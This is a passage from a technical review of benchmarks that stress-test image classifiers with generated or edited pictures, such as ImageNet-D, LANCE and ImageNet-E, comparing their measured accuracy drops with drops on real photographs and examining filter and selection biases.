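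To check the explanation, Vendrow and colleagues photographed a plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and ran the ResNet-50 on the photographs. They conclude that the missing food, rather than the grass, causes the failure. The design is good because it varies the two factors separately. However, they publish only example photographs with predicted labels, and give neither the number of photographs nor an error rate. The examples support the claim that the model fails on real empty plates, but they can't confirm the 15-point drop. A tester would need about 100 photographs with grass and 100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 75%.

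With the learned words, accuracy also fell sharply for a "plate with blueberries" and an "empty stage with no audience", though both results come from generated images alone. The blueberry result suggests that the type of food matters, so a set of plates can differ from ImageNet's even when none is empty.

### What the CLIP filter removes

Even with a learned word, the generator can leave out the object or the context, so Vendrow and colleagues still need their CLIP check. For plates on grass, the check compares each image with "a photo of a plate" and "a photo in the grass", using a separate similarity threshold for each phrase. They set the object threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores for ImageNet's validation photographs of plates. For the context threshold, they inspect a few generated images near each of several score percentiles and choose the lowest percentile at which all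 the inspected images show grass.

The share of pictures that passes both checks varies widely:

| Context | Context threshold | Pictures kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (base images) | none | 92.6% |
| In bright sunlight | 0.124 | 89.9% |
| In the grass | 0.127 | 80.3% |
| In the snow | 0.160 | 73.2% |
| In the beach | 0.175 | 62.9% |
| In the rain | 0.173 | 48.3% |
| Orange object | 0.216 | 41.0% |
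| With a person | 0.181 | 29.9% |

The object threshold is set to reject a fifth of ImageNet's validation photographs, but it rejects only 7.4% of the base images. By CLIP's measure, the generated objects are more typical of their classes than the photographed ones, so they may also be easier to classify. Part of the difference could arise because the generator is guided by a CLIP text encoder, which may make its images score well with CLIP.

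Vendrow and colleagues also showed crowd workers grids of 48 images from ImageNet* and the Bing search engine, with ImageNet photographs as a control. Five workers looked at each grid and marked the images that showed a given class or a given context. They marked the ImageNet* images more often than the Bing images in both tasks, and filtering raised the rate further. ImageNet* also did better in a separate comparison using CLIP scores, which included images retrieved from LAION.

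These comparisons test whether the images show the right things, but not how often a classifier misclassifies them. Vendrow and colleagues don't report the ResNet-50's accuracy on the Bing or LAION images. That would have given a real error rate for beaches and snow, though only a rough one, because web images have confounding shifts of their own. For example, Bing's results for "plate with utensils" were almost all empty plates, and Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, found that a version of ImageNet rebuilt by searching LAION's captions looks distinctly unlike the original.

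The filter may also discard valid pictures that are hard to classify. A plate half buried in snow matches "a photo of a plate" less closely than one in full view, and a ResNet-50 is also more likely to misclassify it. Suppose a classifier errs on 30 of 100 valid pictures, and the filter keeps 90% of those it gets right but only 60% of those it gets wrong. That leaves 63 correct answers and 18 errors, so the measured error rate is 22% instead of 30%. Without a filter, the measured rate can be too high. If the pool also contained 15 invalid images, all counted as errors, the rate would be 39%.

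Dünkel and colleagues found both effects when they compared filters with human judgements. They generated pictures of 100 classes with increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style. They accepted the easy ones automatically, and graduate students labelled the hard ones. At the strongest setting, only 71% of the pictures still clearly showed the class. A filter based on CLIP's text similarity removed 90% of the invalid images, but also 36% of the valid ones. They then built a filter that also compares each picture with its context-free original, using image features from CLIP and DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. It removed 88% of the invalid images and only 12% of the valid ones.

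The choice of filter changed the stress test's result. A ResNet-50's accuracy dropped less on the CLIP-filtered images than on the images that people had accepted, while the drop with the combined filter was nearly the same as with human filtering. With no filter, accuracy was much lower. Dünkel and colleagues chose their own thresholds, so the 36% loss doesn't apply directly to ImageNet*. But ImageNet*'s filter uses the same kind of text similarity, so it probably understates accuracy drops too.

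Testers could measure part of this bias by running the classifier on the one-fifth of ImageNet's validation photographs that the object threshold rejects, and comparing its error rate there with its error rate on the rest. A much higher rate among the rejected photographs would mean that the filter removes hard cases.

Filtering could also favour models related to the filter. At the strongest setting in CNS-Bench, a CLIP vision transformer lost 6 points of accuracy and a DINOv2 model of similar size lost 9, while two transformers trained only on ImageNet lost 12 and 18. CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on far more images, so they may really be more robust. But the filter uses the same two model families, so it is more likely to remove pictures on which their features fail.

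### Accuracy drops and slopes in 23 contexts

For their benchmark, Vendrow and colleagues generated 50 images of each ImageNet class in each of 23 contexts, or 50,000 per context. They tested many published classifiers on the images that passed the filter. For each context, they measured how much accuracy dropped from the generated base images, using only classes with at least five remaining images. This cutoff excludes the classes for which the generator failed most often or the filter was strictest, which may include some of the classes that the context affects most.

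They describe each context with two numbers. One is the accuracy drop, averaged over the classifiers. The other is a slope, which they get by plotting each classifier's accuracy in the context against its accuracy on base images and fitting a straight line. If one classifier is 10 points better than another on base images, a slope of 1 predicts a 10-point lead in the context too, while a slope of 0.5 predicts only a 5-point lead.

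Lighting changes had lower slopes than background changes, and changes to the object, such as its colour, fell in between. "In the water" and "studio lighting" caused similar average drops in accuracy, but water had the higher slope. Vendrow and colleagues conclude that improving a model's ordinary accuracy would help it more with objects in water than in studio lighting.

Invalid images could distort these slopes. If a fraction q of the pictures in a context don't show the object, even a perfect classifier can't score above 1 − q, and the slope shrinks to 1 − q times its true value. With q at 20%, a true slope of 1 becomes 0.8. Invalid images are probably not the main reason lighting contexts have low slopes, since changing the light seems less likely than changing the background to make the generator leave out the object. But they could still reverse the order of two contexts with similar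 slopes.

Vendrow and colleagues did not measure any of the 23 accuracy drops or any of the slopes on photographs. Even the "ordinary accuracy" in the slopes is accuracy on generated base images. They used real images to learn the words, set the object threshold and check the content of the pictures, but the plate photographs are the only ones they used to test whether a failure in a particular context was real.

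### Later generators fitted to a dataset

Newer generators still need to be fitted to the dataset. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on images from 13 generators, then tested them on real photographs and on new images from the same generator. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy was 45.5% on photographs and 79.6% on generated images. With the much newer Qwen generator, it was 9.9% and 97.9%. The paper attributes the gap to generated classes being easier to tell apart. These results come from training on generated images rather than stress testing with them, but they suggest that a newer generator may produce images less like the dataset.

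Even a generator built for a single kind of image can give the wrong baseline error rate. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) tested an existing skin-lesion classifier on melanoma pictures from StyleGAN2, an older type of generator that doesn't use diffusion. The classifier recognised 98.8% of 1,061 real melanomas but only 83% of 1,000 generated ones, so the error rate on generated images was about 16 points too high even without an unusual context. Wiles and colleagues found the opposite bias with Imagen, whose plain pictures were much easier to classify than ImageNet's photographs.

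Results on street scenes are more encouraging. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, fitted Stable Diffusion to Cityscapes, a set of driving photographs in which every pixel has a label such as road, car or person. Their generator takes a photograph's labels and a prompt, so it can redraw the same street at night or in snow while the labels stay roughly correct. They then tested 40 pixel-labelling models, all trained only on Cityscapes, on the generated scenes and on real photographs of the same conditions. They scored each model by dividing the overlap between predicted and true regions by their combined area, then averaging over the types of object.

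Scores on generated images correlated with scores on real images at 0.85 for night and snow, 0.86 for rain, 0.77 for fog and 0.71 for streets in India. With the larger generator SDXL, the correlation rose to 0.89 for fog and 0.93 for India, but changed little for night and snow. Scores on ordinary Cityscapes photographs were less than half as strongly correlated with scores on real night images, so the generated images added a lot of information about which models to trust at night. The correlations don't show whether models scored the same on generated images as on real ones.

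Dünkel and colleagues compared accuracy itself. Their benchmark, CNS-Bench, uses learned words and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that gradually add a context such as snow. The adapters are inactive during the first steps of generation, so the layout of the scene stays much the same as the snow gets heavier. For the comparison, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from OOD-CV, which has ten types of object and a separate test set of photographs in bad weather. They used CLIP to sort the test photographs by weather.

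| Weather | Real photographs | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |

On the generated pictures, accuracy stayed at around 95% up to an adapter strength of 1.5. It began to fall at 2.0, most sharply in fog, but remained above the accuracy on real photographs even at 3.0, the highest strength tested. Testing on generated images therefore greatly underestimated the error rate on real photographs. Fog was the hardest condition in both sets, but this agreement could be due to chance, because there were only 24 real photographs of fog and the 95% interval for accuracy on them runs from 41% to 81%.

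Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to the photographs, many of which are small or noisy or show only part of the object. That is plausible, and it would mean the two sets of images are poorly matched. The paper doesn't report the classifier's accuracy on OOD-CV photographs taken in ordinary weather, so the accuracy drop on real photographs is unknown.

Weak contexts could also explain some of the gap. People could clearly identify the context in only 49% of the main benchmark's pictures at strength 1.5, and in 84% at 2.5. If the weather pictures were similar, the steady 95% accuracy at lower strengths partly reflects snow, rain and fog that were barely visible. To predict accuracy in a real snowstorm, a tester has to match the generated snow to the snow in the photographs, but the strength setting has no fixed relation to the amount of snow a camera would record.

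## Benchmarks that change backgrounds, textures and materials

In the comparison by Dünkel and colleagues, a classifier did better on generated weather than on real weather. Benchmark builders often want a test hard enough to separate strong models, and some get it by discarding the images that models classify correctly. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *ImageNet-D*. Some models score 60 points lower on it than on ordinary photographs, but the size of that drop depends heavily on how the team chose the images. Other teams edit existing photographs instead, which produces smaller drops and makes their causes easier to check.

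### From 61,811 combinations to 4,835 images

Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D in five steps:

1. Choose the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places.
2. Take 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from an existing list and pair each one with each class, which gives 61,811 combinations.
3. Generate images of every combination with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" and "A backpack made of leather".
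4. Run four surrogate models on the images and keep only those that all four misclassify. Three of the surrogates are CLIP models (ViT-L/14, a higher-resolution version of it, and a ResNet-50), and the other is a ResNet-50 without CLIP's text training.
5. Remove images that people judge to be faulty.

This left 3,764 images with changed backgrounds, 498 with changed textures and 573 with changed materials.

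Graduate students did the first round of human checks. Crowd workers then said whether they could recognise the named object in each image and whether the object shown could be used as the named object. According to the supplement to *ImageNet-D*, ten workers judged each image. The researchers threw out the answers of anyone who rejected an obviously good image, accepted an obviously bad one, or answered differently when the same image came up twice. The remaining workers agreed 91.09% of the time.

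These questions are easier than the classifier's task. A worker asked about a plunger only has to find one in the image, while a classifier has to score "plunger" above every other label. In one image, CLIP labelled a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket. The workers' answers are good evidence that the objects are present, but they don't show how often people would name them unprompted.

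### High accuracy on the pool, low accuracy on the benchmark

Before removing the easy images, Zhang and colleagues ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on the whole pool. They later tested other models on the final set:

| Images | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.64% |
| ObjectNet photographs | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.91% |
| Unfiltered pool, backgrounds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 95.79% |
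| Unfiltered pool, textures | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.02% |
| Unfiltered pool, materials | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93.75% |
| Failure-selected set | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 21.9% |
| Failure-selected set | ResNet-101 | 12.64% |

The change of model explains little of the accuracy gap between the pool and the final set. CLIP ViT-L/14 is about 95% accurate on the pool. Its accuracy on the final set is zero because it is one of the surrogates, and Zhang and colleagues kept only images that the surrogates misclassified.

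The published numbers also imply that the benchmark contains at most 4.5% of the images in the pool. CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified 4.21% of the pool's background images, including all 3,764 in the final set. The pool therefore had at least 3,764 / 0.0421, or about 89,000, background images. The same calculation gives at least 8,300 texture images and 9,200 material images, for a total of at least about 107,000.

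For a model that was not a surrogate, let k be the share of the pool that was kept, e the model's error rate on the kept images, and u its error rate on the discarded ones. Then:

error rate on the pool = k × e + (1 − k) × u

CLIP ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 21.9% on ImageNet-D, so its error rate on the kept images, e, is 78.1%. Since the kept images make up 4.5% of the pool (k), they add 3.5 percentage points to its error rate on the pool. That error rate would be 5.4% if the model misclassified 2% of the discarded images, and 22.6% if it misclassified 20%. Both are compatible with its ImageNet-D accuracy, which doesn't measure u, the error rate on the discarded images.

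The score does show that different models tend to make errors on the same images. If ViT-B/16's errors were unrelated to the surrogates' errors, it would do as well on the kept images as on the discarded ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this with one to eight surrogates and found that the accuracy of three outside models fell as they added surrogates, though more slowly after the fourth. The builders can therefore adjust the benchmark's difficulty by changing the number of surrogates. They would have reported higher accuracies from the same pool if they had used two.

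Accuracy on the pool isn't an estimate of accuracy on real photographs either. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 21 points higher on objects in arbitrary backgrounds than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Strange backgrounds are unlikely to help, so the generator probably draws clear, typical objects, as Imagen did for Wiles and colleagues. Problems with ImageNet's labels also lower the score on photographs. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) cites an estimate that around 20% of the labels have some problem. Invalid images in the pool narrow the gap, since they count as errors.

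Even a pool of perfect pictures would give the wrong average accuracy, because it includes every class in every background, however rarely they occur together. Zhang and colleagues also don't report accuracy on generated images without a special background, texture or material, so the accuracy drop among generated images can't be calculated. The drops they report compare generated images selected for causing failures with unselected photographs.

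### Selecting photographs in the same way

As a control, Zhang and colleagues tested three other models on the ImageNet photographs that the surrogates had misclassified. Two of the three, LLaVa and MiniGPT-4, are chat models that answer questions about images.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Failure-selected photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.9% |
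| LLaVa | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

Photographs chosen because some models get them wrong are also much harder for other models, so failures transfer between models on photographs as well as on generated images. All three models did even worse on these photographs than on ImageNet-D.

Faulty labels may explain why the photographs were harder. If 200 of 1,000 photographs had bad labels, and the surrogates all missed 30% of those but only 5% of the rest, the failure-selected set would contain 60 photographs with bad labels and 40 with good ones. A new model would score badly on that set even if its answers were sensible. People checked the images in ImageNet-D, but Zhang and colleagues describe no such check for the selected photographs.

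The control photographs are the ImageNet photographs that the surrogates got wrong, not photographs of benches in swimming pools or knitted backpacks, so the control can't establish that error rates are equal in matched contexts. Selection also hides how common failures were to begin with, because two sets of selected failures can be equally hard even if failures are five times as common in one source as in the other. CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassifies about 25% of ImageNet photographs but only about 4% to 6% of the generated pool.

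A training experiment in the same paper suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the images being generated. Zhang and colleagues continued training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet plus 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. For comparison, they trained another copy with the same number of extra ImageNet photographs.

| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
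|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.4% |
| Easy generated images | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

Training the ResNet-18 with generated images instead of extra photographs raised its accuracy by 17.5 points on ImageNet-D but by only 1.3 points on ObjectNet. If the model had mainly learned to cope with unfamiliar surroundings, we might expect a larger gain on ObjectNet. It may instead have learned how these objects look in Stable Diffusion images. But the gain could also be small because ObjectNet includes unusual viewpoints, which the generated images were not designed to cover. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

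### Chat models with two possible answers

Chat models can describe an object in many ways, which makes their answers hard to score. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked them to choose between two labels, the correct one and the wrong one to which CLIP ViT-L/14 assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would be right half the time on this task, but less than 1% of the time for a classifier choosing from 113 classes, so the chat models' and classifiers' scores aren't comparable.

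LLaVa scored 49.65% on ImageNet-D, about what guessing would produce. On the changed materials it scored 36.28%, so it chose the wrong label more often than the right one. Its image encoder might explain this. LLaVa uses a CLIP encoder (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*), and the original version uses ViT-L/14. The same model helped select the images and supplied the wrong answers, so LLaVa is hardly an independent test of whether failures transfer.

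MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell by 16.8 points, from 88.77% on ImageNet to 71.96% on ImageNet-D. Each question offers two labels, so lucky guesses make the fall look smaller. If a model can answer a share s of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2. By that formula, MiniGPT-4 could answer 77.5% of the questions without guessing on ImageNet and 43.9% on ImageNet-D, a fall of 33.6 points. The wrong label is also harder to reject on ImageNet-D, where it is always the answer CLIP gave, so even the corrected figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the wrong labels.

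In the paper, the newer LLaVa-NeXT scored 64.76%, below LLaVa-1.5's 71.95%, but the two systems use different language models. In the supplement, a LLaVa-NeXT with the same language model as LLaVa-1.5 scored 72.9%. These models all date from early 2024 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how current chat models would do.

### Editing an existing photograph

An edited photograph can keep the same object, pose and framing while the background changes. The tester can then compare a model's answers before and after the change, which removes many of the differences that make generated images and photographs hard to match. But the original comes from a camera and the edited version from a generator, so the fall in accuracy has two parts:

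total drop = (original − reconstruction) + (reconstruction − edited version)

Each name stands for the model's accuracy on that kind of image. A reconstruction is a photograph passed through the generator with no change requested. The first difference estimates how much accuracy is lost to processing, and the second how much is lost to the edit.

| Test | Model | Original | Reconstruction | Edited |
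|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANCE, mixed edits | ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 74.01% |
| LANCE, mixed edits | CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 48.27% |
| ImageNet-E, more complex background | ResNet-50 | 92.69% | 90.72% | 79.34% |
| ImageNet-E, more complex background | CLIP | 80.01% | 75.13% | 64.73% |

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts with an automatic caption of a photograph. A language model changes one detail of the caption, such as the background, an adjective or a nearby object. Stable Diffusion then redraws the photograph to fit the new caption, reusing its record of which parts of the original went with which words. CLIP checks whether the picture changed to match the caption's change. Unlike ImageNet-D, LANCE keeps images regardless of whether a classifier gets them right, so selection doesn't inflate its error rates. However, the photographs come from 15 ImageNet classes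 that researchers had picked because classifiers rely heavily on context to recognise them. The average drop in accuracy over all classes would probably be smaller.

The reconstructions caused almost no errors, so Prabhu and colleagues conclude that image generation was not responsible for the drop. But because a reconstruction keeps the original caption, this control doesn't test the riskiest step, which is changing one part of the picture while preserving the rest.

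Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, tested that step by hiding the backgrounds. They ran LANCE on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the average accuracy of seven classifiers on the objects alone, which was 84.35% for the originals and 71.57% for the LANCE versions. This 12.8-point drop is slightly larger than the 12.3-point drop with the backgrounds visible, so damage to the objects could account for the whole drop in their experiment. Some of the damage may be due to the masks, which could cut off part of an object that had moved during editing.

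In another comparison in the LANCE paper, however, Prabhu and colleagues replaced random words in the captions. The resulting images were nearly as far from real photographs as those from the main method (Fréchet inception distances of 51.6 and 55.4), but ResNet-50 lost only 1.0 point on them, compared with 5.8 on the main set. A general loss of realism therefore can't explain most of ResNet-50's drop on the main set. The evidence against that explanation is much weaker for CLIP, which lost 6.1 points with random edits and 8.0 with the main method's.

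Accuracy may also have fallen because some edits made the original label wrong. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 LANCE images and found the original label still plausible in 95% of their judgements. If 5% of all the edits had made the label wrong, and ResNet-50 had been right on 80% of the originals, that alone would lower its accuracy by about 4 points. Even when the original label is still plausible, the classifier can be marked wrong for a correct answer. When an edit turned the huskies pulling a dog sled into schnauzers, the classifier answered "standard schnauzer", which correctly describes the dogs and is also an ImageNet class.

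### Keeping the object's pixels

A mask of the object's outline lets the generator change the background without redrawing the object. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, used existing masks for 4,352 photographs of animals. Their program redraws the photograph by diffusion, putting the original object back at every step so that it blends into the new surroundings. It steers the background towards more or less visual detail. Other edits put the animal in front of another photograph's background, or shrink, move or rotate it. The eleven kinds of edit produce 47,872 images in total.

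More complex backgrounds reduced accuracy by an average of 9.23 points across the models. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 13.35 points, of which reconstruction alone accounted for 1.97, leaving about 11.4 for the change of background. CLIP's accuracy fell by 15.28 points, and reconstruction accounted for 4.88 of them, nearly a third. Without the reconstruction control, a reader would attribute CLIP's whole drop to sensitivity to backgrounds. CLIP's total drop is 1.9 points larger than ResNet-50's, but it is about a point smaller after subtracting the reconstruction losses.

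Simpler backgrounds also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy, by 7.30 points, though they should have helped if visual complexity were the whole problem. Either the original backgrounds contained useful clues, or the steering introduced faults that the reconstruction test doesn't cover because it involves no steering. The largest drop, 29.92 points, came when Li and colleagues steered the background to mislead another classifier. Much like failure selection, this method searches for bad cases, and the loss was more than twice that from swapping in a random background.

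The size-edit results call for even more caution. ResNet-50 lost 21.26 points when the animal filled 5% of the picture. To make these images, the program removes the animal, fills the hole, and puts back a smaller copy, and the reconstruction control doesn't test any of those steps. A photograph of a distant animal would also show different detail from a shrunken close-up.

For *ObjectCompose*, Malik and colleagues made the masks automatically and used written prompts to redraw the backgrounds. They started with photographs that seven classifiers mostly got right, then tested the same seven on the edited versions:

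| Background | Average accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 97.71% | none |
| Redrawn from the class name | 94.70% | 3.0 points |
| Redrawn from a caption of the original | 91.08% | 6.6 points |
| Coloured | 83.37% | 14.3 points |
| Textured | 81.55% | 16.2 points |
| Optimised to cause errors | 21.65% | 76.1 points |

Choosing photographs that models get right creates a bias that mirrors the one from choosing failures. Some of the original answers were right by a narrow margin, so almost any change to those photographs can cause an error. The set includes few photographs that models originally got wrong, so few changes can correct an error. The drops therefore overstate the average effect of the same edits on ordinary photographs.

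Redrawing the background from a caption is the closest of these changes to a reconstruction because it asks for roughly the original scene, yet it still lowers accuracy by 6.6 points. Subtracting that drop reduces the effect of textured backgrounds from 16.2 points to about 9.5. When the background is redrawn from the class name, the generator adds clues to the class, which may be why this change seems milder. When Malik and colleagues covered the objects, CLIP models still named the right class for 34.6% of these images, compared with 20.1% of the original photographs. With the objects visible, CLIP's average accuracy on the 1,000 photographs rose from 77.43% to 81.59% when the background was redrawn from the class name. Malik and colleagues suggest that this may be because the generator uses a CLIP text encoder.

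The measured drop in accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompts. Malik and colleagues tried four prompts each for colour and texture and reported the one that caused the most errors. On their full set of 5,505 photographs, the mildest texture prompt lowered average accuracy by 9.3 points and the worst by 18.0. With CLIP-style models, the phrases used for classification also affect the result. One large model lost 7.5 points on coloured backgrounds when it compared images with ordinary class phrases, but only 2.9 when the phrases also mentioned the colourful background. A test of real photographs would have to use the same phrases to be comparable.

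*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) uses masked editing to test models that label every pixel. It shrinks objects by 60% and 80% in two sets of edited photographs. On the Pascal-based set, the Segmenter model kept on average 34% of its original score and the older DeepLabV3+ kept 30%. On the COCO-based set, DeepLabV3+ kept 62% and Segmenter kept 57%. Which model looked more robust to the same edit therefore depended on the original photographs.

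Simpler methods than diffusion are still in use. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) cuts objects out of ImageNet photographs and places them on random backgrounds. Its baseline classifier mistook a jaybird on a beach for a sea lion. Cutting and pasting avoids the errors a generator can make when redrawing an object, but the object's lighting, scale and edges may not fit the new scene.

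### Textures and materials change the object itself

Masks can't preserve an object when the benchmark changes its surface. To make a knitted backpack, the generator has to redraw the whole bag, and it may also change the shape, straps and pockets. ImageNet-D's texture and material images also have no original photographs to compare with. Zhang and colleagues paired every class with every material, so their prompts include some combinations that hardly exist, such as a leather ladle. For these, it isn't clear what error rate on real photographs the test is supposed to predict.

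On the unfiltered pool, CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified 5.98% of the texture images and 6.25% of the material images, compared with 4.21% of the background images. This ordering could mean that changed surfaces are harder to recognise, or that the generator more often fails to draw a recognisable object when prompted for an odd surface. The failure-selected scores don't show which explanation is right, because the harder category differs by model. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 33.33% on textures and 18.73% on backgrounds, whereas LLaVa scored 40.53% on textures and 52.89% on backgrounds.

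The changed surfaces move the images further from ordinary photographs. Malik and colleagues measured Fréchet inception distances from ImageNet of 69 for ImageNet-D's background images, 120 for material images and 132 for texture images. But this distance tends to be higher for small image sets, and there are only about 500 texture images.

Stylized-ImageNet is the older way to change textures. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2018, four years before diffusion-based stress tests. A style-transfer program repaints a photograph with the texture of another picture while keeping the main outlines. In a related test, the cue-conflict set, the shape comes from one class and the texture from another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual measure:

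shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias counts only the images on which a model names either the shape class or the texture class, so it does not measure accuracy. A model that gives 30 shape answers and 70 texture answers on 1,000 images has a shape bias of 30%, the same as a model that gives 300 and 700, even though the first model names neither class on 900 of the images.

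ResNet-50 chooses the texture on 70% to 80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). In these images the texture also covers the background. Removing it from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary models about as much as training on stylised images had. Part of the apparent preference for an object's texture was therefore a response to the background. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) raises a different objection, that the "texture" also contains colours and pieces of outline from the second object. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also shows examples in which the style-transfer program copied shapes along with the texture.

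Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on stylised images, probably the original cue-conflict set, since the classifiers' scores all correspond to whole numbers of images out of that set's 1,280. Across the 20 classifiers in the supplement, the rank correlation between these scores and those on ImageNet-D's textures is about 0.79. The agreement is fairly good for two such different methods, but it may mostly reflect general quality, since better models tend to do better on both. The vision transformer ViT-B/32 is an exception, coming second on the stylised images with 42.34% but scoring only 12.25% on the generated textures, about the same as ResNet-34.

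Models trained on stylised images give a stronger test of whether the older method predicts results on the newer ones. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 8.81% on ImageNet-D, against 10.22% for the baseline. In *ImageNet-E*, its average drop was 16.98 points, slightly more than the 15.72 of an ordinary ResNet-50. Malik and colleagues found that two small transformers trained on stylised images lost an average of 29.8 points on textured backgrounds, while the ordinary versions lost 18.7. Learning to ignore one artificial kind of texture did not protect these models from others. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still applies the stylised test, using a smaller version of ImageNet, and finds that training with language shifts models towards shape.

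### Newer generators and graded changes

Jia and colleagues selected prompts instead of single images. For each of ten animals, they started with 20 prompts and used a program to recombine and alter them over eight rounds, favouring those whose pictures a classifier got wrong. One resulting prompt describes two green dogs wearing clothes and stretching on a foggy day. Z-Image, a recent open generator, made the pictures. The selected prompts caused errors more than 84% of the time. CLIP models scored 38.25% on 1,000 of the images, and the newer SigLIP2 models did better.

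This set is still selected for failures, so the 38.25% figure doesn't measure how often CLIP misidentifies animals in fog. One advantage of selecting prompts is that a photographer could try to stage a chosen prompt and measure the error rate on new photographs, provided the prompt doesn't require something unrealistic, such as green dogs. The search uses CLIP to judge whether the pictures still show the right animal, which is a drawback in a benchmark that also tests CLIP.

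*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests chat models on pairs of original and altered images, partly made with the newer generators GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The models answer questions about the original alone, the altered image alone, and both together. Testing the originals separately gives the baseline that ImageNet-D lacks, though the originals are a mix of web images and generated ones.

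All these tests apply a change at one strength or a few. Dünkel and colleagues instead increase the strength gradually and record each classifier's failure point, the lowest strength at which it misclassifies a given image. They tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can depend on the type of change and its strength, so the best classifier in light snow may not be the best in heavy snow.

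## Photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings

To judge whether a generated benchmark exaggerates models' failures, a tester needs to know how much accuracy models lose on real photographs of unusual scenes. Several teams have measured this by staging photographs, searching the web for them, or sorting pictures uploaded by wildlife watchers. Accuracy usually fell by about 10 to 25 percentage points. But the photographs also differed in framing, pose and type of object, so the losses can't be attributed to the setting alone.

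### How much of the ObjectNet drop comes from framing

ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, contains 50,000 photographs of household objects in 313 classes. Crowd workers took them with a phone app, varying the background, object rotation and camera angle. On the 113 classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, the best models of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

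Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, while ObjectNet photographs often show several objects in a cluttered room. Borji drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran classifiers on the boxes alone. This recovered 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy, roughly a quarter to a third of the original drop. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

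When Borji ran the same code on whole photographs and on boxes, cropping to the boxes improved accuracy by more, 20 to 30 points. However, Borji's scores on whole photographs were lower than those Barbu and colleagues reported, which left more room for improvement. Adding even 25 points to Barbu and colleagues' best results would not close the gap with ImageNet. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which tested newer models trained on more images, also found a solid improvement from cropping.

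Cropping is only a rough correction, because a tight box also removes surroundings that can help a classifier. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) cropped ImageNet photographs to each labelled object, then widened the crops as far as possible without touching another object's box. Accuracy was about 10% higher on the wider crops, though these also left out objects whose boxes overlapped. If tight boxes also lower accuracy on ObjectNet, framing accounts for more of the original drop than Borji's 10 to 15 points.

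ObjectNet changes background, rotation and viewpoint together, and its baseline comes from a different source, ImageNet, so it can't be used to measure the accuracy drop for a single context. The drop also varies greatly between models. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 scored 34 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 8 points lower.

### Searching for deer in the rain

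For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2021) took both the ordinary and the unusual photographs from search engines, which avoids ObjectNet's baseline problem. They searched for ten kinds of animals and vehicles with phrases such as "in fog" and "on grass". Crowd workers then labelled the time of day, weather and location in each image. The dataset has more than 20,000 photographs, but some combinations are still very rare or missing. For example, it has only two photographs of deer in the rain and none of frogs in falling snow.

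They count night, fog, rain and snowfall as uncommon, along with locations that are rare for the object, such as a ship on grass. The table gives the accuracy drop from common to uncommon settings, in percentage points:

| Model | Time of day | Weather | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 | 23 | 20 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11 | 17 | 19 |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| CLIP | 0 | 17 | 15 |

The weather column mostly reflects fog, which appears in 575 of the 986 bad-weather photographs. It also includes some of the effect of location, because half of the bad-weather photographs show the object in an uncommon location, compared with 25% of the others. If an uncommon location lowers a ResNet-50's score by 20 points in any weather, this imbalance accounts for about 5 of the 23 points.

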